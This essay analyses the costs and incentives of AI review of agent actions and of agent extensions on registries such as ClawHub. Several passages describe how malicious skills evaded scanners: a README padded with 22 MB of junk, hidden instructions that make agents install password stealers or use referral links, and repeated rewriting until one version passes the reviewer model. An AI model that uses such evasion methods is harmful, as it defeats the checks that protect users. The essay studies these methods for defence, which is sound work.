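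Demand for tokens may be growing faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that token use grows about tenfold a year, while supply for a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. The estimate of token use is based partly on totals for Google and for all providers together, which include chatbots and search summaries as well as agents.

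Growth inside an AI company can be faster still. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. A year at that rate would be a 4,096-fold increase, so it can't last long. While it does, a system that reads these agents' logs has to read about twice as much each month.

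*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that two years' production of AI chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. If 100 million agents each took 1,000 actions a day, reviewing every action at half a cent would cost $500 million a day. The figure of 1,000 actions is an assumption, and fixed rules could review many actions without a model.

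Agents also seem to be spending more of their time changing things rather than just reading. Stein sorted tools into those that fetch information, those that help an agent reason, and "action" tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. If agents' tool calls shifted in the same way, every thousand calls would include 2.4 times as many actions to review, on top of any growth in the number of calls.

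That assumption is very uncertain because the shares are based on downloads. Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server, though an agent might never call a given tool or might call it ten thousand times. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser. These are harder to review with fixed rules. Stein points out that a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has clear risks, while a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware. A reviewer has to look at the context to tell the two apart, so both the number of reviews and the tokens per review may rise.

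Longer tasks also add to the tokens per review. Epoch AI puts the average coding-agent request at around 25,000 tokens of input, compared with about 6,000 for the average request on one large model marketplace. Epoch AI also estimates that the same stock of Nvidia chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million when each has 128,000. A sixteenfold increase in input therefore cuts output fortyfold, which is a problem for any reviewer that reads an agent's whole history.

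### How many payments agents make

The number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to Stein. This 34-fold increase doesn't show how fast payments grew, because a server might handle a million purchases a day or none at all. Stein, who developed the monitoring with the Bank of England, lists agents' share of all transactions as something future work could track.

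Growth in the value of agents' payments also wouldn't show how fast the amount to review is growing, because the number of reviews depends on the number of payments. Ten thousand payments of one cent need ten thousand reviews, while a single payment of $100 needs one. If agents start buying services from one another in tiny amounts, as Mastercard expects, the number of reviews could grow much faster than the total amount spent.

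### How fast prices are falling

Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper range from 7% a year to 13-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. It fell at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year.

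Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 21,024 list prices, including prices for models that are not the cheapest at their level of capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a fixed level of capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: about 10% to 59%). Most of that drop came from new models that did more for a similar price, while individual models' prices fell by only about 7% a year. The index did not fall between January and July 2026.

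A registry that keeps the same model gets Zhu's 7%. To get anything like the 13-fold fall, it has to keep switching to the cheapest model that matches the old one, and test each new model before trusting its verdicts. For example, a company still using Claude Haiku 4.5 saves nothing from the lower price of version 5.5.

The table shows how the bill changes over a year if the total text that reviewers read grows 4.6-fold, as the capacity to run agents does, or tenfold, as token use does.

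| What the buyer does | Fall in price | Bill if reading grows 4.6-fold | Bill if reading grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the same model (Zhu) | 1.07-fold | 4.3 times as high | 9.3 times as high |
| Pays a typical price for fixed capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 2.8 times as high | 6 times as high |
| Finds the cheapest model for a two-year-old level of performance (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | about the same | 2.1 times as high |
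| Finds the cheapest model for a fixed level, average rate (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | about a third as high | about three-quarters as high |

The 4.7-fold and 13-fold figures measure the cost of answering a test question, so they include changes in how many tokens a model uses. Zhu's figures measure the cost per token. Zhu also tried to measure the cost of a completed task but could not establish a decline, though the data covered few models and relied on token counts from a single point in time.

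Both approaches also depend on benchmarks, and a model may have seen the questions in training. Zhu was able to test nine benchmarks for this and found signs consistent with it in six. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but the estimated price then fell much more slowly under two of Zhu's three statistical methods. A cheap model that matches an older one on science questions may also be worse than the older one at spotting a malicious skill.

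### Why a cheap reviewer may not stay good enough

All these estimates hold capability fixed, but a reviewer may need more capability each year. An agent that works for longer and uses more tools can do harm in ways that a weaker model doesn't recognise. *The Price of Progress* found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. If reviewers have to keep up with the best agents, they need the newest models too, and lower prices for older levels of capability won't help them much.

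Moving to a stronger model can cost more than a year of falling prices saves. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much per token as Haiku 5.5, so a registry that had to switch from Haiku to Sonnet would lose more than it gained from a 13-fold fall in price. Epoch AI also thinks tokens from large models may become more expensive if demand keeps outgrowing supply.

Attackers also benefit from cheap models. Someone who can buy access to the reviewing model could rewrite a malicious skill 100 times and scan all the versions for about 12.5 cents on Haiku 5.5. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed. Real attempts are not independent, and a registry can limit how often a publisher submits. Still, a reviewer's error rate on ordinary skills is a poor guide to how it will do against someone who keeps trying.

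Cheap reviewers may also remain useful, because checking can be easier than doing. A small model can recognise a command that deletes a customer database even if it couldn't build the database itself. If Haiku 5.5 reviews every item and passes 5% of them to Fable 5.2, which costs 80 times as much, the average cost per item is 1 + (0.05 × 80) = 5 times that of Haiku alone, or a sixteenth of the cost of using Fable for everything.

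The total cost of such a cascade falls little if only the cheap models drop in price. Fable accounts for four-fifths of the cost, so a 13-fold fall in the first reviewer's price would cut the total by just 18%. The company would save more by sending fewer items to Fable, provided the first reviewer could safely clear the rest.

A talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, describes a similar tension in testing AI models. A given level of performance quickly gets cheaper, but reasoning models do better on many tasks the more is spent running them. A company that wants the best available review could therefore spend more each year even as last year's quality becomes almost free.

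### Human follow-up does not get cheaper with tokens

Token prices don't directly affect the wages of the people who check flags. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 actions and a 5% false alarm rate, tokens cost $5,000 and human follow-up cost $254,500. If the number of actions grows 4.6-fold and the cost of each AI review falls 13-fold, the token bill drops to about $1,800, but the human bill rises to $1.17 million. The total grows 4.5-fold, compared with 4.6-fold if the cost of each AI review had not fallen.

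Better models could help by raising fewer false alarms. To keep the cost of human follow-up at $254,500, the company would have to cut its false alarm rate from 5% to about 1% in the first year and to about 0.15% in the second. In the third year, even eliminating false alarms would not be enough. If the share of harmful actions stayed the same, there would be more than 92,000 correct flags, which would cost about $462,000 to check.

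## What happens when the platform pays?

Whoever pays for AI review has a financial reason to buy more only while an extra dollar of review prevents more than a dollar of their own losses. Because this leaves out other people's losses, a platform that hosts extensions may stop reviewing them well before its users would want it to.

A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Call the amount of review r, and suppose each unit costs c, including its share of human follow-up. Without review, an extension has a probability p0 of causing a loss L, counted across everyone who installs it. The platform bears a share s of that loss. Each unit of review removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left, so

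residual risk = p0 × e^(−kr)

where k measures how effective each unit is. The platform tries to keep its total cost as low as possible:

total cost to the platform = cr + sL × (residual risk)

One more unit of review costs c and saves the platform about k × s × L × (residual risk). The saving shrinks as the risk does, and the platform stops when the saving equals the cost, which happens at

residual risk = c / (ksL)

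A platform that bears a tenth of the loss therefore leaves ten times as much risk as one that bears all of it.

Suppose each unit of review costs 7 cents and removes about half of the remaining risk (k = 0.7). Without review, one extension in 100 would cause a $10,000 loss.

| Share of the loss the platform bears | Spending on review per extension | Residual risk | Expected loss to everyone, per extension |
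|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 cents | 1 in 100,000 | 10 cents |
| 10% | 46 cents | 1 in 10,000 | $1 |
| 1% | 23 cents | 1 in 1,000 | $10 |
| 0.1% | nothing | 1 in 100 | $100 |

When the platform bears a tenth of the loss instead of all of it, it saves 23 cents on review, but the total expected loss rises by 90 cents. The platform's own expected loss is 10 cents in every row, so its accounts would look normal even if it reviewed far too little.

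Cheaper review reduces residual risk. If c falls tenfold, a platform that bears a tenth of the loss leaves no more risk than one that bore the whole loss did at the old price. The formula for residual risk doesn't contain p0, so if twice as many publishers turn malicious, the platform buys about one more unit of review and the risk returns to its old level, as long as the platform notices the change. Attackers may also prefer lax registries, in which case strict review lowers p0 too and is worth more than the model implies.

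The tenfold result depends on review working equally well at every step. No available reviewer may be able to recognise some attacks. If these attacks alone cause a loss in 1 extension in 10,000, the fully responsible platform leaves a risk of 1.1 in 10,000 and the platform that bears a tenth of the loss leaves 2 in 10,000, which is less than twice as much. A weak incentive to review therefore raises risk most where more review would have stopped the attacks.

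### How much of the loss a platform bears

The model comes from the economics of liability. In the 1980s, the economist Steven Shavell explained why making people pay for the harm they cause encourages them to take care, but often not enough care. They may not own enough to pay for the harm, and their victims may never sue. For example, a registry with $1 million can pay at most 1% of a $100 million loss. If victims recover money in only one such case in five, the registry's expected payment is at most 0.2% of the loss.

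*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. It compares the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. Computing and accumulated knowledge are quickly lowering the cost of doing the task, but the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. The paper argues that early AI products did well in chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check the output in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, so it becomes rational for a company to deploy agents without checking their work, keeping the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

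This argument is theoretical and depends on verification staying a human job. If AI reviewers can do most of it, the cost of verifying falls too, and the gap may not widen. Catalini and colleagues reject this solution because AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the agents they check, so their approval creates false confidence. They want liability rules that make companies bear more of the rare, very large losses, which in the simple model means raising s.

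The main objection is that platforms already bear more than their legal share, because they lose users when something goes wrong. If a platform would legally owe $1,000 of a $10,000 loss but would also lose $9,000 in future business, it would buy as much review as if it owed the whole amount. ClawHub provides some evidence for this. According to Unit 42, published reports of malicious skills in February 2026 prompted ClawHub to start screening skills.

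A platform's reputation suffers only if users notice the harm and can trace it to the platform. Unit 42 found a skill called money-radar that posed as an adviser on brokerages, banks and crypto exchanges. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and instructed the agent to use the publisher's referral links. A user steered towards a worse brokerage would probably never know, and so would have no reason to leave ClawHub. Stolen passwords are more likely to cause a scandal, so a platform that cares about its reputation has more reason to look for skills that steal passwords than for skills that give biased advice.

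### How ClawHub reviews a skill

When ClawHub began scanning in February, OpenClaw described the process as follows.

1. ClawHub packs the skill's files into a ZIP archive with fixed compression and timestamps, so that identical contents give an identical archive.
2. It computes the archive's hash, a fingerprint that changes if any part of the archive changes.
3. It looks up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal's language-model reviewer, Code Insight, has already judged that archive, ClawHub uses the stored verdict.
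4. Otherwise, it uploads the archive, and Code Insight reads the whole skill, starting with SKILL.md and continuing to any scripts.
5. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones.
6. It rescans every active skill daily.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a "Yahoo Finance" skill that every antivirus engine had passed. Code Insight, which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, flagged the skill because it included instructions for users to download and run a program, which turned out to be a trojan.

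By June, ClawHub had added a second stage called ClawScan. According to OpenClaw, an OpenAI Codex agent gave the final verdict after weighing the results of three scanners alongside the skill's origin and moderation history. The scanners were VirusTotal, ClawHub's own static analyser and SkillSpector, an NVIDIA tool that combines fixed rules with a language model to look for hidden instructions, excessive permissions and gaps between what a skill claims to do and what it does. ClawHub also began to publish a "skill card" with each skill, which lists who published it, what it can do and what ClawScan found.

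The scanners rarely flagged the same skills, though OpenClaw had expected them to agree on most. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the scanners' results on 67,453 skills as of May 31. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and SkillSpector flagged 32,856. Both flagged 3,286, only modestly more than the roughly 2,545 expected by chance if their flags were unrelated. All three scanners flagged the same skill in just 468 cases.

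The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal compares bundled files with known malware, while SkillSpector mostly checks how much power a skill has and whether its description is honest about it. SkillSpector gave a skill called Granola its maximum risk score because the skill copies a user's meeting notes using the login on the user's computer. The skill discloses this openly, and the researchers think ClawScan was right to pass it.

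In the simple model, every unit of review removes the same share of the remaining risk. These results suggest that adding a different kind of reviewer brings a platform closer to this than running the same one again. They don't show how much risk each scanner removes, because Koc and colleagues measured how often the scanners agreed, not how often they were right. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, and many of those must have been harmless.

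Catalini and colleagues' worry about shared blind spots applies more to the last stage, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave 99.6% of the verdicts. A skill written to fool that one model therefore had a good chance of getting past the whole system.

### Whether a rescan is a new review

A daily rescan could mean that a language model rereads every skill each day, or only that ClawHub looks up each skill's stored verdict. Rereading all 67,453 skills daily would cost about $615,000 a year at 2.5 cents per skill, the price of one reading by a mid-priced model, while looking up the verdicts would cost almost nothing.

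OpenClaw has not said which it does, but the February design suggests lookups. An unchanged skill has an unchanged hash, and VirusTotal immediately returns any Code Insight verdict it already holds for that hash. The skill pages are consistent with this. ClawHub's *VirusTotal security* (2026), the page for a skill called clawsec-feed, showed a verdict that was only hours old when someone saved a copy on May 1, as it would if ClawHub refreshes the VirusTotal results every day. But ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026), a page for another skill saved at about the same time, still showed ClawHub's own verdict from February 16.

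ClawHub seems to repeat its own review when it changes models. The February 16 verdict came from GPT-5 mini, a small model. By May 31, GPT-5 mini and another small model together accounted for only 0.4% of verdicts, or about 270 skills. ClawHub already had 13,729 skills at the end of February, so GPT-5.5 had probably reviewed most of them again.

Daily lookups are still useful. VirusTotal combines results from around 70 antivirus engines, and a program that none of them recognised on Monday may be known malware by Friday. But the lookups can't detect changes outside the archive. The publisher of money-radar could change the product list on its website without altering the skill or its hash. A model that read the same archive again would also miss the change, unless it opened the website.

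### Who supplies the review, and what happens if they stop

OpenClaw says it has a partnership with VirusTotal and a collaboration with NVIDIA, but it has not published payment terms for either. It says ClawHub runs the full set of scans on thousands of published skills and updates a day, using "millions of LLM tokens" on GPT-5.5, but does not say who pays for the tokens.

The amounts are probably modest. If "thousands" means 3,000 a day and each review costs the same 2.5 cents, the bill is about $27,000 a year. An agent that opens files and investigates may use far more tokens than a single reading. Datadog estimates that investigating a typical software package costs 17 cents, and at that rate the same reviews would cost about $186,000 a year.

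NVIDIA seems to contribute software more than computing. According to OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), SkillSpector runs on the operator's own machine and uses a language model only if the operator supplies a key for one, so the operator normally pays for the tokens. SkillSpector is open source, so ClawHub could keep running it if NVIDIA stopped maintaining it, but ClawHub would then have to update the rules itself as attackers changed their methods.

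VirusTotal, which Google owns, can limit or withdraw its service. VirusTotal's *More intelligible API quotas, onboarding handholding and VTDIFF fix* (2022) explains that customers can have limits per minute, per day and per month, and that the first one they reach applies. ClawHub presumably has generous limits, but if it were cut to 500 lookups a day, checking 67,453 skills once would take about 135 days.

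Koc and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of what ClawHub would lose without VirusTotal. Of the 206 skills ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150, and at least 116 of those had no flag from either of the other two scanners. The true loss would be smaller than these counts suggest, because GPT-5.5 could have detected some of the malicious skills without help. But it could be larger for malware hidden inside compiled programs, which a language model can't read directly.

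This may already have happened. In September 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Audits* still listed VirusTotal, but only as supporting evidence alongside ClawHub's own analysis. By late November, OpenClaw had removed it from the list without giving a reason. The list now consists of SkillSpector, ClawScan and A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. ClawHub may still use VirusTotal without listing it. ClawHub has also had time to build its own review, but a registry that had depended on VirusTotal alone would have been left with none.

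A platform that relies on an outside scanner also has to work around its gaps. The current version of A.I.G can't inspect compiled Python files, so until Tencent releases a fix, ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them. This puts very little burden on ClawHub, but honest publishers who use such files have to repackage their skills.

### What still got through

Unit 42 examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Five cases don't show how often the registry misses malicious skills, and Unit 42's parent company sells competing protection. The cases are still some evidence of the limits of review on this budget.

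Two of the skills were disguised as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They contained instructions for the agent to visit a web page and run a command that installed a password-stealing program. More than 300 malicious skills had used the same method a few months earlier. One skill had a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit, and the other had no verdict.

In a third skill, omnicogg, the attacker hid the attack at the top of a README file and then added 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files because they take too long or cost too much to read. At four characters per token, the file is roughly 5.5 million tokens, so reading it once with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $44, if the model could take in that much at once. The padding cost the attacker nothing. A fixed rule that holds back any skill with an enormous text file would stop this trick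 at almost no cost.

The security firm JFrog exposed the omnicogg skill in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May. Better models would not have shortened this delay, because someone at ClawHub only had to read JFrog's report and delete the skill. ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them, so it probably had too few people following security news. A platform that bore more of its users' losses would have a stronger reason to hire more people to do this.

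### Stores that take a commission

ClawHub earns nothing when someone installs a skill. Phone app stores, by contrast, have long taken a percentage of each sale and used it to pay for review. A 15% commission on a $10 extension brings in $1.50, which would cover the 69 cents that a fully responsible platform spends in the example above. Four sales would bring in $6, enough to pay for a $5 check by a person as well. Free extensions bring in no commission, so the paid ones have to subsidise their review.

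A commission changes the store's incentives in two opposing ways. A profitable store has more to lose if its users leave, which makes it more careful. It also loses income whenever it rejects an extension that would have sold. Ignoring later effects on its reputation, the store gains from approving an extension as long as

expected commission > chance of harm × s × L

Suppose an extension would sell 1,000 copies and earn the store $1,500. If it is malicious, users lose $100,000, and the store has to pay a tenth of that. On average, the store then profits from approving the extension as long as the chance that it is malicious is below 15%. If the store had to pay for the whole loss, the limit would be 1.5%. The most popular extensions bring in the most commission and also do the most damage if they are malicious, because more people have installed them.

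A free registry has less reason to approve doubtful extensions, although it may want a large catalogue to attract users. ClawHub's reviewer doesn't seem to approve skills without scrutiny. It marked a Roku remote-control skill as suspicious, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because the skill could receive commands through channels it didn't properly disclose. It also blocked a browser tool that contained no ordinary malware but advertised ways around websites' bot protections.

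A platform can also charge for the agent product and give better review to customers who pay more. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic opened a marketplace of Claude add-ons to companies on its Team plan in February and began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for Enterprise customers. Anthropic tells everyone else to read the code themselves. The Enterprise plan has a minimum of 20 seats, so a company of ten would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has employees.

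Token prices can't easily explain this, since even an expensive model can scan an add-on for about ten cents. Following up on flags and answering customers' questions costs more, and Anthropic may also want to give companies a reason to choose the more expensive plan. Large customers can probably also make Anthropic bear more of the loss, because they can negotiate contracts and take a lot of revenue with them when they leave. Whatever the reason, small companies get less protection, even though they are less likely to employ someone who can read the code.

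### A laboratory that watches its own agents

When an AI company reviews agents that its own staff use, it bears most of the loss if an agent misbehaves. A coding agent could delete the company's code, leak its passwords or spoil an experiment. The simple model predicts that such a company will buy a lot of review, and OpenAI appears to do so. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's system reviews every interaction instead of a sample, and it covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months.

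As a rough estimate, if OpenAI reviewed 20 million runs, each log held 100,000 tokens and the reviewer read it once, the input would cost $4 million at the list price of GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI pays for computing rather than the list price, so its real cost per token is lower, though a stronger model or repeated readings would raise the total. Besides reducing accidents, the reviews let OpenAI learn from the logs how its models misbehave before it sells them to others.

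Even so, OpenAI's reviews come up to half an hour after the agent has finished. A company that bears the whole loss still has a reason not to check every action in advance, because the checks would delay its own researchers. Later review makes sense if the company can usually undo the damage, for example by restoring code from a backup or replacing a leaked password.

The incentive is also weaker for harm outside the company. If an internal agent broke into another firm's server, that firm would bear much of the loss, and the laboratory would be in the same position as a registry whose users lose money.

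### One review for every user

The best argument for having platforms pay is that they can review an extension once for everyone. If 1,000 people install a skill and each has an AI reviewer check it for 2.5 cents, they spend $25 in total. The registry can do the same check once for 2.5 cents and show all of them the result.

The saving in people's time is much larger. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small firm, Workloft, ran SkillSpector on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files, using only the tool's fixed rules. The scan took just over five minutes and produced 276 serious findings. The firm checked them all by hand and found nothing malicious. At five minutes per finding, that check would take 23 hours. Another company with the same plugins would have to repeat much of it, though 30 of the 107 items were Workloft's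 own skills, which no public registry would have reviewed.

ClawHub only partly delivers this saving. ClawScan marked 25,504 skills, or 37.8% of the catalogue, as suspicious, meaning users should investigate them before trusting them. Paying staff to check each of these skills once, at $5 for five minutes' work, would cost about $128,000. If 100 users each spend five minutes checking every skill, their time is worth almost $13 million at the same rate. The number of users is an assumption, but the platform saves money by leaving the follow-up to every user, and their time doesn't appear in its accounts.

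Some users will skip the reading and install the skill anyway. OpenClaw tells them that a pass doesn't replace their own judgment, which is fair advice but hard to follow for someone who can't read code. ClawHub now tries to make judging a skill easier by hiding low-confidence findings and by showing how much power a skill has separately from whether it looks suspicious.

Platform funding also helps small publishers. A student who writes a useful skill can publish it on ClawHub and have it reviewed. If the verdict seems wrong, the student can request a rescan, as OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* explains. A fee for each review might deter some small publishers.

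When the platform pays for review, attackers get it free too. VirusTotal found 314 malicious skills from a single ClawHub account, disguised as tools such as finance trackers and automatic updaters. At 2.5 cents each, reviewing them would have cost about $8, none of it paid by the publisher.

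## What happens when publishers or developers pay to be reviewed?

The account that uploaded 314 malicious skills to ClawHub paid nothing to have them reviewed. A registry could introduce three kinds of charge: a registration fee for opening a publisher account, a submission fee for each extension the publisher adds, and a deposit that the registry returns after a few years unless the extension turns out to be harmful.

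The three charges treat an honest publisher and a bulk attacker very differently.

| Charge | Cost to an honest publisher with one skill | Cost to an attacker with 314 skills |
|---|---|---|
| Registration fee of $25 | $25 | $25, or 8 cents per skill |
| Submission fee of $16 | $16 | $5,024 |
| Deposit of $100 for three years | about $15 in lost interest at 5% | up to $31,400 |

The big software stores mostly charge for registration. Apple's developer program costs $99 a year, and Apple waives the fee for eligible nonprofits, schools and government bodies. Google charges $25 once for a Google Play account and $5 once for a Chrome Web Store account. Neither company charges extra to review each app. The game store Steam charges $100 per game and returns the money once the game has earned $1,000, which makes the fee closer to a deposit.

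No large agent registry appears to charge publishers. ClawHub lets anyone with an established GitHub account publish for free, and the official registry for MCP servers requires publishers only to prove they control a GitHub account or a web domain. An attacker can open more GitHub accounts at almost no cost, so these checks are better at stopping impersonation of known publishers than bulk uploads.

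### What a fee would have to cover

The fee at which a registry breaks even on an extension is

fee = (price per scan × number of scans) + (chance of a human check × cost of the check)

Suppose the registry scans the extension every day for three years with Claude Haiku 4.5, at $0.0125 a scan, and there is a 5% chance that a person has to look at it. That person's review would cost $50 for 50 minutes at the $60 an hour used earlier, which is enough time to read a skill properly.

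(0.0125 × 1,095) + (0.05 × 50) = 13.69 + 2.50 = $16.19

If a registry charged each publisher a one-time fee of $25, as Google Play does, the fee would cover the review of one extension with some money left over. Apple's fee adds up to $297 over three years, enough to review 18 extensions.

The scanning part of the total is probably too high, because an extension that hasn't changed rarely needs to be scanned again. The table compares daily scans with monthly scans for a publisher who updates monthly. Both columns include the $2.50 for human follow-up.

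| Model | Break-even fee with daily scans | Break-even fee with monthly scans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $3.87 | $2.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $16.19 | $2.95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $112.00 | $6.10 |

The estimated cost of human review could easily be too low. ClawHub's own reviewer marked 37.8% of skills as suspicious, and if a person spent 50 minutes on each of those, the average cost would be $18.90 per skill instead of $2.50. Updates would raise the cost further. If each of 36 monthly versions had its own 5% chance of a human check, the registry would expect to pay for 1.8 checks, or $90. Someone who cleared last month's version could clear this month's faster, but a registry would still learn more about the fee it needs from its false alarm rate than from token prices.

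A fee of $3 to $20 would put off people who upload in bulk and earn little from each listing. A $16 fee on each of the roughly 4,000 ClawHub listings that looked like spam in February would have cost their publishers $64,000 in total.

The same fee would put off hobbyists. Someone who writes a skill to dim the lights at home gains nothing from sharing it, and may not want to pay $16 so that strangers can use it safely. Many would leave their skills on GitHub, where other people can copy them without review. A registry could then report a cleaner catalogue while a larger share of the skills in use went unreviewed.

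A small fee won't stop an attacker who expects a profit. Suppose a malicious skill that gets through earns the attacker $10,000, and the registry catches 95% of such skills before they do any harm. The attacker still expects to earn $500 per attempt, so a $16 fee makes little difference. To wipe out the profit, the registry would also need a deposit D such that

0.05 × 10,000 = 16 + (0.95 × D)

which gives a deposit of about $509. If the registry caught only half of malicious skills, the deposit would have to be almost $10,000. Deposits therefore work best at registries that already review well, and even there the amount is more than most hobbyists would hand over.

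Deposits have other problems. A registry that keeps forfeited deposits profits from calling a harmless extension harmful, though it could remove this incentive by giving the money to victims. Attackers can pay with stolen cards. They can also take over an honest publisher's account and upload a harmful update, and the publisher then loses the deposit.

A fee also doesn't guarantee that the registry spends the money on review, because the fee doesn't change the platform's share of any loss. A registry could collect $16 per extension and spend two cents of it on review.

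### When the reviewed party picks the reviewer

When a registry charges a submission fee, the publisher pays but the registry still decides who reviews. A publisher who hires the reviewer directly has more influence, because the reviewer wants to be hired again.

An AI reviewer can be lenient without anyone lying. A slightly higher threshold for flagging problems leads to fewer complaints from paying publishers, but the reviewer also misses more problems, which may not come to light for months, if at all.

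Publishers can also submit a skill to several reviewers and advertise only the favorable verdicts. If three reviewers each catch 90% of malicious skills and make independent mistakes, a malicious skill submitted to all three has a 27% chance of passing at least one review.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons each year and measure air and water pollutants.

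Factory managers, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $480 at the time, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently writing down numbers without taking all the measurements, and the regulator hardly looked at the reports.

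The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

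Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new one, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a drop of about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants they had been randomly assigned to. The difference therefore came from the incentives, not from dishonest firms staying away.

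The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. These plants faced the greatest risk of punishment from accurate reports, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the pollution limit.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the results, because auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per audit under the new system, but taking the measurements properly cost them about 26,000 more than skipping them.

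### How far Gujarat applies to AI review

A registry could copy most of this design cheaply. Publishers would pay a fixed fee into a pool, and the registry would assign each extension at random to one of several approved reviewers. Having Claude Fable 5.2 repeat 20% of the reviews would add about two cents to the average cost per extension. Having a person repeat them at $50 each would add $10, raising the $16 fee to $26.

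Repeat checks are harder to interpret for software than for pollution. Two laboratories that measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but ClawHub's scanners rarely agreed. When two reviewers disagree, the registry's operators can't tell which one to penalise. Two similar models could also agree and both be wrong.

One way to address this is to test reviewers on cases where the answer is known. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A registry could mix known malicious skills into the ones each reviewer checks, then pay the reviewer based on how many it catches and how many harmless skills it flags. The test would be a weaker measure of how well reviewers catch new kinds of attack, which the registry can't plant because it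 doesn't know about them.

The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator with the power to punish. A registry has similar power over publishers because it can remove their extensions, but nobody has comparable power over a large AI company that receives a bad evaluation.

### Bond ratings

Gujarat's auditors were small firms with little reputation to lose. Large, famous reviewers might be expected to resist pressure from paying clients, and credit rating agencies provide a test. An agency grades how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it, and a better grade lets the issuer borrow at lower interest. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970. Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers.

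*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general change in the economy can't easily explain this, because it would have affected Moody's ratings of those bonds too.

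The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. According to Jiang and colleagues, this lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

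The comparison doesn't show which agency was right before 1974. S&P may have been too strict, and charging issuers may have made its ratings more accurate. But it isn't obvious why accuracy would improve only for the bonds with the largest conflicts of interest.

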